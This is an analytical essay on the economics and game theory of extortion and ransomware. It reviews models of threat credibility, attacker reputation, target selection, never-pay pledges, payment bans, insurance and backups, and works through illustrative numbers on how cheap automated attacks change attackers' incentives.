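Better policing raises the ransom, because a family that expects to recover the money is willing to pay more. But it also makes kidnapping less attractive, since the crime is worthwhile only if a × D / (1 + a) is more than q times the kidnapper's loss from being caught. Iqbal and colleagues also let the chance of capture depend on whether the kidnapper kills or releases the hostage. Releasing the hostage remains the better choice if killing makes capture more likely. If killing made capture less likely, even a calm kidnapper might do it, and the family would have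 a second reason to doubt that paying helps.

### How much a victim should pay

A victim usually doesn't know whether the attacker will never carry out the threat, would profit from carrying it out, or has a temper. The probability p represents this uncertainty, and s does the same for the promise.

For a single demand, as with Alice and Bob, paying is better when

R < (p + s − 1) × D

Paying changes the chance of the harm from p to 1 − s, so the largest ransom worth paying is the reduction in that chance multiplied by the harm, D. If p and s add up to less than 1, paying raises the chance of the harm, so even a one-dollar ransom isn't worth paying. The probabilities below are illustrative, and D is $100,000.

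| p | s | Most worth paying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | $20,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | $85,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | $45,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The first row might describe a human extortionist who often doesn't bother to follow through but usually keeps a bargain. If execution becomes automatic and p rises to 0.95, the most worth paying more than quadruples. But software that makes threats easier to carry out also makes them easier to repeat. If easy re-extortion cuts s to 0.5, the figure falls to $45,000, and if s fell to 0.25, it would be back at $20,000. Easier threats therefore raise the most worth paying only if p rises by more than s falls.

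Counting re-extortion as a lower s is rough because it treats every broken promise as if the full harm followed. The attacker may only want another payment, and a victim who gets a second demand can repeat the calculation with a new p and s. The rule also gives only the most a payment could be worth, and the attacker may settle for much less.

### Two models of digital extortion

Ethereum is a cryptocurrency network in which "validators" confirm transactions. Each validator deposits 32 ETH, the network's currency, as a stake, and the network destroys part of the stake if the validator appears to cheat. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) models an attacker who can make a validator appear to cheat but can't withdraw its stake. The attacker can therefore profit only by threatening to trigger the penalty.

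The penalty, D, is at least 1 ETH on a full stake and grows with the share of other validators that were recently penalized. If a third of the network is penalized at about the same time, each of those validators loses its entire stake. Bhudia and colleagues find that the victim will pay up to D minus the cost of raising the money, and that the attacker will demand that maximum.

This depends on c being negative. Bhudia and colleagues say that if triggering the penalty costs the attacker anything, the attacker does better to do nothing. But to keep validators honest, the network pays a reward to whoever reports one that cheats. An attacker who triggers the penalty and then reports it might collect that reward, and if it more than covers the costs, the threat is credible. Bhudia and colleagues think this is likely because the costs are small, although they also say that an attacker can't be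 sure of reporting first. The threat's credibility seems to me less certain than their conclusion suggests.

The promise is more credible. A smart contract (a program on the network that moves money when set conditions are met) can hold the ransom and release it to the attacker only if the validator leaves the network unharmed. Otherwise the money goes back to the victim. The network records both events publicly, so s is close to 1 even if the parties don't trust each other, provided that the contract's terms are sound. Shavell and Spier's threatener lacked this commitment, which lets a single payment end the extortion.

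Bhudia and colleagues compare this with an attacker who sells safety for a limited time and can then come back. A rational victim wouldn't pay more over all the rounds than the single ransom, so each payment should be much smaller. They expect some attackers to try it anyway, because a frightened victim may pay nearly the full amount the first time, hoping the problem will go away.

Most ransomware has no such contract, and *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) models what takes its place. Whether or not the victim pays, the attacker can either restore the files or delete them. Restoring files costs something and deleting them costs almost nothing, so on costs alone the attacker would always delete them. Two kinds of reputation change this incentive. The attacker gains trust by restoring files after payment and loses it by deleting them. The attacker's threats become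 more credible when it deletes files after a refusal, and less credible when it restores them.

If victims cannot learn whether an attacker keeps promises, the attacker gains nothing by keeping them, and in the only equilibrium the victim refuses to pay and the attacker deletes the files. In the victim's rule, p is 1 and s is 0, so the most worth paying is zero even though the threat is perfectly credible.

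If trust is worth more to the attacker than the cost of restoring the files, s rises to 1. The victim then pays any ransom below both the value of the files and the most the victim can afford, and the attacker restores them. If the ransom is above either limit, the victim refuses and loses the files. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker who wants to be paid has to be open to counteroffers, since it usually doesn't know those limits.

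In their model, the files also lose value while the two sides negotiate, because the victim is losing business that payment can't recover. If the files are worth $100,000 at first and lose $5,000 in value each day, then after eight days the victim should pay no more than $60,000, even to an attacker who is certain to restore them. Delay hurts the victim and also lowers the most the attacker can get, so both have a reason to settle quickly.

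Zhang and colleagues take the value of trust and of a credible threat as given. Both have value to the attacker only because there will be other victims, so neither has any within a single extortion.

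## Models of one attacker and many victims

If Alice has more victims after Bob, she may gain by pressing the button. It costs her $500 and gets her nothing from Bob, but the next victim may pay because of what happened to him. She can also spread the cost of preparing the threat over many victims. Both effects make threats more credible. Who gets threatened at all also depends on how many victims an attacker can reach, and it depends more on the attack cost k than on the execution cost c.

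### Investing before the first demand

Konrad and Skaperdas (1997), in *Credible threats in extortion*, study a gang that decides, before it approaches anyone, whether to invest in the means to retaliate. The potential victims are unsure whether it has. When there are few potential victims, the only equilibrium has no extortion, but when there are many, every subgame-perfect equilibrium includes extortion and some expected loss from violence.

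A much simpler example than their model, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. A gang can spend $50,000 on enforcers. Whether or not it does, it asks every shop in town for $1,000. If a shop refuses, a gang with enforcers wrecks it, costing the owner $10,000, and the owner then pays the $1,000 anyway. A gang without enforcers can do nothing.

In a town with 20 shops, enforcers would bring in at most $20,000, even if every shop refused at first. That is less than they cost, so no gang hires them and the owners can safely refuse. In a town with 100 shops that all refuse, enforcers would bring in $100,000, so a gang would hire them and universal refusal can't last. Universal payment can't last either, because if every owner paid on demand, the gang could collect $100,000 without hiring enforcers, and then no owner would have a reason to pay.

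The stable outcome lies between the two. The gang breaks even on hiring enforcers if 50 owners refuse, so half of the 100 owners refuse and half pay. The gang hires enforcers with a probability of 1 in 11, which makes refusing cost an owner $1,000 on average, the same as paying. In a town with 1,000 shops, 50 owners still refuse, so 95 percent pay, although the gang is no more likely to hire enforcers.

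Reusable attack software resembles this investment, though that is an inference Konrad and Skaperdas don't make. An attacker builds or buys the software once, before making any demand, and can then use it on every victim. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (Ryan, Fokker and colleagues, 2021) similarly models the money a gang spends on making decryption reliable as an upfront cost that doesn't grow with the number of targets. Victims also often can't tell how good an attacker's tools are.

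If the resemblance holds, cheaper software lowers the number of victims an attacker needs. If enforcers cost $5,000 instead of $50,000, a gang would hire them in any town with more than five shops. The resemblance is weaker when an attacker can prove its power, for instance by sending the victim some of the stolen files, because a gang without enforcers can collect only when the owners are unsure whether it has them.

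In a later paper, *Extortion* (1998), Konrad and Skaperdas found that gangs may respond to increased police protection by increasing their activity, so more policing doesn't necessarily help.

### Punishing one victim to frighten the next

Game theorists usually approach reputation through the chain-store problem. A chain has a store in each of twenty towns, and a local rival in each town decides in turn whether to open. The chain can answer with a price war, which hurts the rival but also costs the chain money. In the twentieth town no later rival is left to deter, so the chain won't fight. A fight in the nineteenth town therefore can't frighten the last rival, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed that if rivals think there is a small chance that the chain is the type that always fights, an ordinary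 chain has a reason to imitate that type.

*Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) models a threatener who can also ask for money. Suppose Alice threatens Bob and then Carol, who sees what happens to Bob. Each victim has $10,000 to lose and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that Alice is "tough", meaning that she always carries out her threat after a refusal. Otherwise she is "weak" and carries it out only if she gains by it.

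1. Carol comes last, so a weak Alice would never press the button on her. Carol pays up to $10,000 times the chance that Alice is tough, which is $100 if she has learned nothing new.
2. If Bob refuses and Alice does nothing, Carol knows that Alice is weak and pays nothing. If Alice presses, Carol takes the chance of toughness more seriously. Pressing costs $500, so it pays a weak Alice only if Carol's estimate rises to at least 5 percent.
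3. A weak Alice therefore presses about 19 percent of the time, which is exactly often enough to leave Carol's estimate at 5 percent. If she pressed more often, pressing would be weaker evidence of toughness and Carol wouldn't pay enough to cover the cost.
4. Counting both types, Bob faces a 20 percent chance that a refusal will cost him everything, so he pays up to $2,000.

Without Carol, Bob would have paid only $100 on the same 1 percent suspicion. In the chain-store model, a suspicion this weak would not help the chain in a game this short. Dal Bó and colleagues explain the difference by noting that when the payment can vary, a victim will pay a little to avoid a small risk.

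This effect is much stronger when threats cost less to carry out. If pressing costs Alice $100 or less, the $100 that Carol would pay anyway covers the cost. A weak Alice then always punishes Bob for refusing, so he pays up to the full $10,000. If pressing costs $1, a suspicion of 1 in 10,000 is enough to get the same result.

More victims strengthen the effect again. Dal Bó and colleagues also allow for victims who never pay. Let α be the share of victims who would pay if it made sense, and n the number of victims left, counting the present one. With two or more left, a weak Alice punishes every refusal as long as the victims' suspicion that she is tough is at least

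c / (α^(n−1) × (1 + D/c)^(n−2) × D)

The table gives this threshold with D at $10,000 and α at 30 percent. The experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* put the baseline payment rate for ransomware at about 30 percent.

| Victims left | Suspicion needed if c is $500 | Suspicion needed if c is $1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 38 | 1 in 9 million |
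| 4 | 1 in 240 | 1 in 27 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 81 trillion |

When each punishment costs Alice a dollar and she has five victims, no sensible person could be certain enough that she is bluffing. A reputation for following through therefore costs her almost nothing. Because a weak Alice would punish too, punishing doesn't convince anyone that she is tough, but doing nothing would prove that she is weak.

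People who never pay fare badly. Alice, the attacker, doesn't know who they are until they refuse, and then she harms them to make later victims more likely to pay.

Dal Bó and colleagues apply the model to Thomas Maloney, a judge in Cook County, Illinois, who took bribes from defendants. In a 1996 case, Judge Richard Posner wrote that Maloney's incentive to be harsh on defendants who hadn't paid didn't mean he had acted on it. The legal scholar Ian Ayres criticized this reasoning in 1997, arguing that those defendants deserved new trials, partly because sentencing them harshly would have helped Maloney get money from others. Dal Bó and colleagues think their model settles the debate in favor of Ayres. The model shows that even a judge with few cases left has this incentive, but it can't show whether Maloney acted on it, which was Posner's point. They also note that the game may have other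 equilibria.

An attacker can build a reputation only if later victims see what happened to earlier ones and know that the same attacker was responsible. Ransomware gangs with a brand name and a public leak site meet both conditions. Ryan and colleagues suggest that such a gang may even give up a ransom by walking away from a low counteroffer, so that future victims will offer more. An unnamed program that extorts people who never hear of one another has no reputation to protect. A reputation for ruthlessness can also hurt the attacker. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that carrying out threats may make others less cooperative and rule out profitable trade with the victim.

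### Threats that other people carry out

Sometimes the threatener only has to complain, and others do the harm. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2020) reverses the usual numbers, so that one potential victim faces a long series of possible extortionists. A boss deals with many workers, one at a time. Each worker chooses how hard to work, the boss chooses what to pay him, and the worker can then send a message to all the later workers. These messages can deter the boss from cheating a worker, because she can expect the later ones to punish her for it. But a worker loses nothing by sending a message, and the later workers can't see whether it is true.

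If a complaint would cost the boss $1,000, a worker can get up to $1,000 by threatening to complain unless she pays, whether he has worked hard or done nothing. Hard work therefore earns him nothing extra, and Barron and Guo prove that nobody works in any equilibrium.

They give several less extreme real cases. Some hosts on the rental site Airbnb changed guests' accommodations at the last minute, then wrote scathing reviews of guests who complained, which deterred others from asking for refunds. In the early days of eBay, sellers threatened buyers with bad reviews to stop them from complaining. At a General Motors plant in Fremont, California, in the 1980s, some workers threatened to file formal grievances to get away with absenteeism and drug use.

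The threatener's execution cost in this model is exactly zero, the case in which Alice would be indifferent between pressing the button and not pressing it. Barron and Guo get around this by assuming that workers can commit to their threats. In an earlier draft, they acknowledge that without commitment, or something like it, there is always an equilibrium in which workers don't follow through. But they show that a mild preference for keeping one's word is enough to restore the main result.

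Investigating whether a complaining worker did his job can help. If later workers punish the boss more severely when an inspection confirms that the worker did his job, a hard worker has a stronger threat than an idle one, so workers again have a reason to work. Investigating whether the boss paid him typically doesn't help, because it doesn't show whether he deserved the money.

### Why attackers left most people alone

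In these models the attacker can threaten every victim in turn. Real attackers have had to choose among potential victims. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research works out how attackers' costs affect this choice and calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort". Even with two million attackers, the two billion internet users of the time would have outnumbered them a thousand to one.

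*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) separates attacks by how their costs grow. Doubling the size of a mass attack, such as a spam campaign, adds little to its cost, but a targeted attack costs twice as much for twice as many victims because each one takes work. In one documented spam campaign, 350 million emails brought in $2,800. If that campaign just broke even, an attacker who spent an hour on each target at the minimum wage could reach only 386 people for the same money.

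Targeted attackers therefore need victims who are worth far more than average and whose wealth they can see. Such people are rare, since fewer than 2 percent of Americans have more than the average wealth. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* gives this as part of the reason many people who neglect basic security never come to harm.

Personalizing each email by hand was too expensive for mass attackers. It might multiply the response rate by 4.5, but in the spam example it would be profitable only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each message. Language models come much closer to that cost than humans do, and *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that they allow targeted attacks on a large scale without human experts.

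Extortion has usually combined the two kinds of attack, since contacting victims can cost little while negotiating with them takes time. The same combination explains why email scammers use a story so notorious that most people laugh at it. In a catalog of emails that promise a share of a hidden fortune, 51 percent placed the money in Nigeria and another 34 percent in other West African countries. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that the absurd story helps the scammer by discouraging skeptical people from replying, which leaves the few who are likely to send money. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but corresponding with everyone who replies takes hours, and the time spent on anyone who later backs out is wasted.

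Herley's model applies to any attacker who has to spend something on each target. If an attack costs C and a successful one nets G, attacking everyone is profitable only if the share of people who would yield G is above C / (G + C). If that share is 1 percent, G has to be more than 99 times C. When the share is below the threshold, the attacker has to guess who the good targets are, which becomes very hard when they are rare.

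Suppose 1 person in 100,000 is a good target, attacking one gains 100 times what an attack costs, and the attacker can rank a good target above a bad one 90 percent of the time. Among 200 million people there are 2,000 good targets, and the most profitable plan is to attack only about 80 of them. The rest escape because finding them would cost more in attacks on bad targets than it would bring in.

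Herley notes that if C, the cost of a failed attack, is zero, an attacker has little reason to be selective about targets. A scammer whose software handles the correspondence would therefore have no need for an absurd story and would do better with a believable one. Software would also weaken a defense that Herley recommends, sending attackers fake victims who waste their time, because its effect is proportional to what that time is worth.

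### An attacker who learns from every victim

Attackers who reach more people learn more about which ones will pay. *Does AI Benefit Cyberattackers More?* (Li and Liao, 2025) simulates one ransomware attacker and nine targets over 100 rounds, with both sides using AI that improves with experience. The targets' data is worth between 100 and 900 units. The chance that an attack succeeds depends on how the attacker's AI compares with the target's. A target pays whenever the demand is no more than its data is worth. The attacker raises its next demand on a target by 10 percent after a payment and lowers it by 10 percent after a refusal.

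In the run that Li and Liao present in detail, the attacker's total money grew over time, with some setbacks. Its AI finished ahead of the AI of six targets and behind that of the other three. The attacker's profit grew more slowly, or fell, against targets with better AI. Li and Liao think the attacker probably did well because it learned from all nine targets, while each target learned only from the attacks on itself.

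This asymmetry is plausible, and Li and Liao note that victims often keep the details of a breach private. But it is an assumption of the simulation, as are the rules for how fast each side learns, so the result is better evidence of the asymmetry's possible effects than of its size.

The simulation offers little evidence about cheap attacks, because every attack costs 20 percent of the value of the target's data. The attacker drops any target from which it expects a loss. If half of its attacks succeed and it demands the full value of the data, it keeps targeting only those that pay more than 40 percent of the time. Targets that usually refuse are therefore safe in this model, but only while attacks cost this much.

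### The break-even payment probability

An attack on one victim is profitable on average if the chance of being paid, multiplied by the ransom, is more than the attack cost. The break-even payment probability is therefore

k / R

This is the same as Herley's condition for attacking everyone, since his C is k and his G is R − k.

Suppose the ransom is $200,000 and a human-run attack takes 40 hours of work at $100 an hour, so the cost per attack, k, is $4,000. The attacker breaks even if 2 percent of victims pay. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year can attack 50 victims, so one payment covers the year's costs. If an automated attack costs $10, the attacker breaks even when 0.005 percent of victims pay, or one in 20,000.

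The table shows the attacker's average profit per victim for victims who are more or less likely to pay.

| Chance that the victim pays | Human-run attack | Automated attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | $56,000 | $59,990 |
| 5% | $6,000 | $9,990 |
| 1% | −$2,000 | $1,990 |
| 0.1% | −$3,800 | $190 |
| 0% | −$4,000 | −$10 |

Automation hardly changes the profit on each attack against the victims most likely to pay. It changes the profit much more for victims less likely to pay, in the lower rows, where attacks that used to lose money become profitable.

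### How scarce attention protected people who refuse

A human attacker would be more selective than the 2 percent figure implies. Suppose there are more than enough victims with a 30 percent chance of paying to fill the attacker's 2,000 hours. Each 40-hour attack on one of them makes an average profit of $56,000. Attacking a victim with a 5 percent chance of paying would make an average profit of $6,000, but the attacker could make $50,000 more by spending those hours on a victim with a 30 percent chance. The attacker therefore ignores everyone below 30 percent.

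The attacker's limited attention helped victims here. An organization with a reputation for refusing only had to look less promising than other targets for the attacker to spend its hours elsewhere, even if attacking it would still have been profitable. This protection required nothing more of refusers, since attackers avoided them out of self-interest.

If software does the work, the attacker can threaten one victim without leaving another alone, and the cutoff falls from 30 percent to 0.005 percent. If the attacker thinks an organization that has sworn never to pay has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving in, attacking it now brings an expected profit of $190. To be safe, the organization would have to convince the attacker that the chance is less than 1 in 20,000. Few organizations could, because directors change and a policy made in calm times may not survive a real emergency. A payment ban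 would have the same problem, since even rare violations could keep attacks profitable.

The attacker might not check whether a victim has a never-pay policy, and a policy the attacker hasn't read can't deter the attack, even if the victim means it. Suppose one victim in ten would certainly refuse to pay. Skipping those victims would save a human attacker $4,000 each, so checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than $400 per potential victim. In an automated attack, skipping them would save $10 each, so checking would have to cost less than $1.

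People who refuse to pay can therefore expect more threats than before, and whether the attacker carries them out depends on how easy that is. If it takes almost no effort or money and other victims are watching, the reputation models predict that the attacker will usually do it. Refusing still denies the attacker the ransom, but it no longer keeps the attacker from making threats.

The $10 in this example is an assumption, and the real figure may be much higher. Model use in *Ransomware 3.0* cost less than a dollar per run, but Herley argues that an attacker's costs also include finding victims, turning access into money, and all the attempts that fail. If each attempt costs $10 and only 1 in 100 gets far enough to make a demand, k is $1,000 and the break-even payment probability rises to 0.5 percent. That is a quarter of the human-run figure, compared with a four-hundredth when k is $10.

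Attackers can also reduce one another's profits. Herley observed that mass attacks increase the supply of stolen passwords and hijacked computers until they are worth very little, and that attacks on millions of people are easy to notice, which attracts competitors and defenders. Ransoms could also fall, because a victim who has just paid one extortionist has less money for the next and less reason to believe that paying works. But they would have to fall a long way before refusers were safe again, because an attack that costs $10 per victim still breaks even if 1 victim in 200 pays a $2,000 ransom.

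## Models of never-pay policies and payment bans

Long before ransomware, economists studied never-pay policies as a way for governments to deal with kidnappers. The United States says it never gives in to hostage takers, and Israel has taken the same position. The policy is meant to deter kidnappers by leaving them nothing to gain, but hostage taking has continued. The models that explain why also apply to a company that vows never to pay a ransom.

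### A pledge that its maker wants to break

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit in advance to refusing to bargain. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, restated the game in three steps.

1. The government decides how much to spend on protection. More spending makes a kidnapping more likely to fail before anyone takes a hostage.
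2. The hostage takers weigh that risk against the chance that the government will give in, and they attack if they expect to gain.
3. If they take a hostage, the government concedes or refuses.

At the first step the government doesn't know how much a refusal will cost it, because that depends on who is taken hostage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a kidnapping has a 60 percent chance of succeeding. The hostage takers gain 100 if the government concedes, lose 20 if it refuses, and lose 50 if the attempt fails. If they are certain of a refusal, they expect to lose 32, so they don't attempt a kidnapping. They attempt one if they think the chance of a concession is above about 44 percent.

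The government loses 60 if it concedes, because conceding encourages later kidnappings. If it refuses, it loses 30 for most hostages but 200 for a classroom of children. It can sincerely pledge never to concede and keep the pledge for most hostages, yet prefer to break it for the children. Economists call such a policy time inconsistent. If the hostage takers have an even chance of seizing someone that important, they expect a concession half the time, so they attack.

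Real governments have faced this choice. In 1974 Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for schoolchildren held hostage in Maalot, and in 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration traded arms for the release of three American hostages.

Sandler and Arce list four conditions for a no-concession policy to work. The hostage takers must believe the pledge, the government must know beforehand what refusing will lead to, the hostage takers must gain only from concessions, and protection must be good enough to stop kidnappings from succeeding. They doubt that any of these holds in practice. If protection were that good, the pledge would hardly matter. The third condition fails for groups that want publicity or martyrdom. If a refusal brought the hostage takers 20 in publicity, a failed attempt lost them only 10, and they had a 60% chance of taking hostages, they would expect to gain 8 even if the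 government was certain to refuse.

People who extort money seldom want martyrdom, but they can lose very little when they fail. If hostage takers lost 1 from either a refusal or a failed attempt, they would attack whenever the chance of a concession was above 1.7 percent. This threshold is again the break-even payment probability. When attackers lose so little by failing, a never-pay pledge deters them only if they are almost certain it will be kept.

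### What can hold a victim to a refusal

Suppose a company in this position faces a harm D of $100,000, with a threat credibility p of 0.95 and a promise credibility s of 0.9. By the victim's rule for one threat, paying is worthwhile up to $85,000. If the attacker asks for $50,000, paying leaves the company $35,000 better off on average than refusing, so a commitment to refuse has to make paying at least $35,000 worse.

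A law can commit companies to refusing ransom demands by penalizing payment. Sandler and Arce write that tying a government's hands would take something like a constitutional amendment or a costly punishment, and a payment ban is the equivalent for companies. Such a ban is hard to enforce. Dey and Lahiri (2021, *Should We Outlaw Ransomware Payments?*) point out that payers can split a ransom into smaller sums, use cryptocurrency and route the money through several accounts. If the authorities discover one payment in ten, the penalty has to be above $350,000 to outweigh a $35,000 benefit from paying. The attacker can also ask for less. For example, if the expected penalty is $40,000, a company may refuse a demand for $50,000 but accept one for $40,000. Once a company has paid illegally, the attacker can also threaten to reveal the payment.

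Publicly announcing a never-pay policy works by making a later concession embarrassing and damaging to the victim's reputation for refusing. Lapan and Sandler studied the loss of reputation in a multi-period version of their game. Weill (2014), in *Exodus*, a law review article on ransoming captives, finds that announced "red lines" about what a state will not pay have largely failed to restrain states. A hostage's family negotiates once and puts all the pressure it can on the state, which will have to negotiate again. Each concession then becomes the starting point for the next negotiation.

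Weill recommends that states commit in advance to a structure and procedure for making the decision, instead of to a particular decision. A company could similarly require an outside trustee to approve any payment, since a trustee who doesn't suffer the harm feels less pressure to pay. This fails if the directors can dismiss the trustee immediately, or if the attacker doesn't know about the arrangement or thinks the directors will find a way around it.

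Insurance can commit a company to refusing, or do the opposite. In the model of Perdikakis (2026), in *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand*, a policy can cover the losses that follow a refusal, the ransom, or both. The most that an attacker can get from an insured company is

D + cover for the ransom − cover for refusing

Suppose the loss from refusing to pay, D, is $100,000 and the company's insurance policy covers $80,000 of it. Refusing then costs the company only $20,000, so it won't pay a ransom larger than that. If the policy also reimburses $50,000 of a ransom, the attacker can demand $70,000, and all of the extra cover goes to the attacker. If the policy instead covers the full loss from refusing and none of a ransom, the company has no reason to pay, and the attacker can earn only what the stolen data sells for.

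This works only if the attacker knows what the policy covers. When attackers can't see the contract, they base their demands on the cover they think companies usually have. If companies are also short of cash, ransom cover lets them pay sums they couldn't otherwise pay, and Perdikakis finds that insurance can then raise attackers' income and leave companies worse off. A legal cap on ransom cover restores the benefit. Sophisticated ransomware groups search a victim's network for its insurance policy, and security specialists advise companies not to keep digital copies. That advice makes sense for a policy that reimburses ransoms, but a company with good cover for the losses from refusing would want the attacker to find its policy. In 2021 the insurer AXA announced that it would stop selling new policies with ransom cover in France, after French officials complained that such cover encouraged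 payment.

### How one payment costs other victims

Besides affecting the victim, a ransom payment raises the risk for everyone else, because it gives attackers money to expand and a reason to continue. Economists call this kind of harm to people outside a decision an externality. In the University of Kansas's *Corporate victims of ransomware may make matters worse by paying attackers* (2025), the information systems researcher Debabrata Dey compares it to a paper factory that pollutes a river and harms the fishermen downstream.

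The online supplement to Dey and Lahiri's paper on this externality includes a two-period version of the model that can be worked by hand. Suppose there are 100 firms, and attackers hit ten of them this year. The ransom is $100,000 and refusing costs $130,000. Each payment raises every firm's chance of an attack next year by one percentage point. Next year is the last, so any firm hit then will pay.

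A firm saves $30,000 by paying this year. Its payment also raises its own risk of paying $100,000 next year by one percentage point, which costs it $1,000 on average, so it pays. If all ten firms pay, they save $300,000 together. But the risk to each of the 100 firms rises by ten points, so attackers hit ten more firms on average next year and collect another $1 million.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off when all of them make it. With these numbers, a firm acting for itself refuses only if refusing costs less than $1,000 more than paying, but the firms as a group do better to refuse as long as the extra cost is less than $100,000.

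### When a ban helps

A ban can get firms out of a prisoner's dilemma, but it also stops payments that were worth making. Dey and Lahiri's 2021 paper distinguishes these cases using an infinitely repeated game between two firms. In one version, each firm has a 10 percent chance of being attacked in each period, a payment in the previous period adds ten percentage points, and a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now. The ransom is again $100,000.

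| What refusing costs | What the firms do | Effect of a ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $109,900 | Neither pays | None |
| $109,900 to $111,000 | One pays, one refuses | Lowers their total costs but hurts the payer |
| $111,000 to $122,000 | Both pay | Helps both |
| Over $122,000 | Both pay | Hurts both |

A ban helps only in a narrow range of conditions, and a government would rarely know whether firms were in that range. In 2021 Dey and Lahiri therefore thought a complete ban could be excessive, and preferred partial bailouts for firms that refuse to pay, a tax on ransoms, or both.

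Their later paper, *"Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks* (2025), is more favorable to bans because it also considers attackers who anticipate firms' decisions when setting their demands. Such an attacker raises the ransom until paying saves a victim very little. The victim's payment still brings more attacks on everyone, so firms never end up in the bottom row of the table. Dey and Lahiri prove that a ban always lowers the firms' total costs in this case. A tax or subsidy works against an attacker whose demands are fixed, but an attacker who adjusts them could respond in a way that makes victims more willing to pay.

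These results assume that every firm obeys the ban and that payments attract attacks. The second assumption is less certain when attacks are cheap, because an attacker who can already reach every firm for $10 each has few attacks left to add. If each payment in the two-firm game added one point of risk instead of ten, a ban would help only when the cost of refusing was between about $100,900 and $101,800. Against an attacker who adjusts the ransom, a ban would still help, but its benefit would shrink toward zero as payments had less effect on attacks. Even then, payments may fund better tools or draw in new attackers.

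### Backups as an alternative to a pledge

Backups lower D, so a company that has them may prefer to refuse even without committing to a never-pay policy. In *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017), a victim pays only if the ransom is no more than the value of the data its backups would fail to restore. Backing up twice as often halves both the data a company would lose and the most it would pay to recover it.

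Companies in the model still don't back up enough. One that expects to pay a low ransom backs up no more than it would if ransomware didn't exist, which makes attacking worthwhile and raises the demands on everyone. Laszka and colleagues compare this with what the companies would do if someone coordinated them. The result depends on what an attack costs, which they measure in arbitrary units for a group of 100 organizations.

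| Cost of attack effort | Effect of coordinated backups |
| --- | --- |
| Above 15 | Attackers stay away without any coordination |
| Between 10 and 15 | Coordinated backups can drive attackers away |
| 10 or less | Attacks continue, but coordination still lowers the companies' losses |

Laszka and colleagues write that "deterrence is not a realistic option" against attackers with low costs. Backups share this weakness with pledges to refuse payment but, unlike pledges, they still limit the damage when they fail to deter an attack. They don't help against a threat to publish stolen data.

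The model also has two groups of organizations. When one group has more to lose, the attacker concentrates on it and the other group does better. Backups in one group can therefore shift attacks to the other. An attacker whose software could attack both groups at full strength would have less reason to shift.

Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019) combined Lapan and Sandler's game with Selten's model of a hot-tempered kidnapper. According to the summary in *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (Galinkin, 2021), they found that victims differ in how much they will pay and that a large ransom gives them more reason to take precautions. If precautions cost too much, victims go without them and accept the risk.

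Galinkin's own model treats each attack as a lottery ticket, which leads to the same break-even condition as before. Galinkin used estimates from 2017 and 2018 to put the cost of an attack at $4,200, close to the $4,000 human-run attack in the earlier example, and 2021 figures to put the average ransom at between $170,404 and $312,493. About 54 percent of attacks encrypted data. Attackers would then break even if between 2.5 and 4.6 percent of the victims whose data was encrypted paid, and an estimated 56 percent were paying at the time. If half as many had paid, attackers would still have made an average profit of more than $21,000 per attack. If the cost of an attack fell to $10, the break-even rate would fall to around 0.01 percent.

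Galinkin concludes that governments should reward companies for keeping backups off-site, where an attacker can't reach them, and should reconsider letting companies deduct ransoms from their taxes. Galinkin also writes that insurance does nothing to reduce attackers' incentives. This is right for insurance that reimburses ransoms, but in Perdikakis's model, insurance that covers the cost of refusing to pay can reduce those incentives.

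*Should the Ransomware be Paid?* (Fang, Xu and Zhao, 2020) models a situation in which some attackers are fakes who take the money and never restore the files. Victims can't tell them from genuine attackers, so a larger share of fakes lowers s, the chance that paying recovers the files, for everybody. If 40 percent of attackers are fakes, even a victim certain to lose the files otherwise should pay no more than 60 percent of their value. Fang and colleagues conclude that fake ransomware may be more common than expected because it can be very profitable. Enough fakes could persuade victims to refuse to pay without any ban, and their refusal would also ruin the genuine attackers. Fang and colleagues also find that having a backup doesn't always help the victim, since restoring files from it has its own costs.

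### A partial ban against cheap attacks

Some firms would lose so much by refusing to pay that banning them from paying does more harm than good. Dey and Lahiri suggest in their supplement that a ban could exempt these firms. Britain plans to limit its ban in another way, by applying it only to public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to PYMNTS's *Governments Weigh Ransomware Payment Bans as Hackers Grow Bolder* (2026).

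Suppose that 1,000 firms look the same to an attacker. A ban covers 990 of them, and they all comply. The other 10 are free to pay and do so 20 percent of the time, when the ransom is $200,000. An attack on a firm picked at random therefore brings in, on average,

1% × 20% × $200,000 = $400

The table compares the average profit from an attack under this ban and under other rules. The first row assumes that all 1,000 firms would pay 20 percent of the time if allowed.

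| Rule | Human-run attack ($4,000) | Automated attack ($10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No ban | $36,000 | $39,990 |
| 990 firms banned, attacker can't tell which | −$3,600 | $390 |
| All firms banned, 1 in 1,000 pays anyway | −$3,800 | $190 |
| All firms banned, nobody pays | −$4,000 | −$10 |

The partial ban protects all 1,000 firms from the human attacker, including the ten exempt ones, because finding those ten would take too many wasted attacks. The automated attacker still profits, spending $10,000 to attack every firm and collecting $400,000 from the exempt ones. So it still attacks the banned firms, which can no longer pay to end the attacks.

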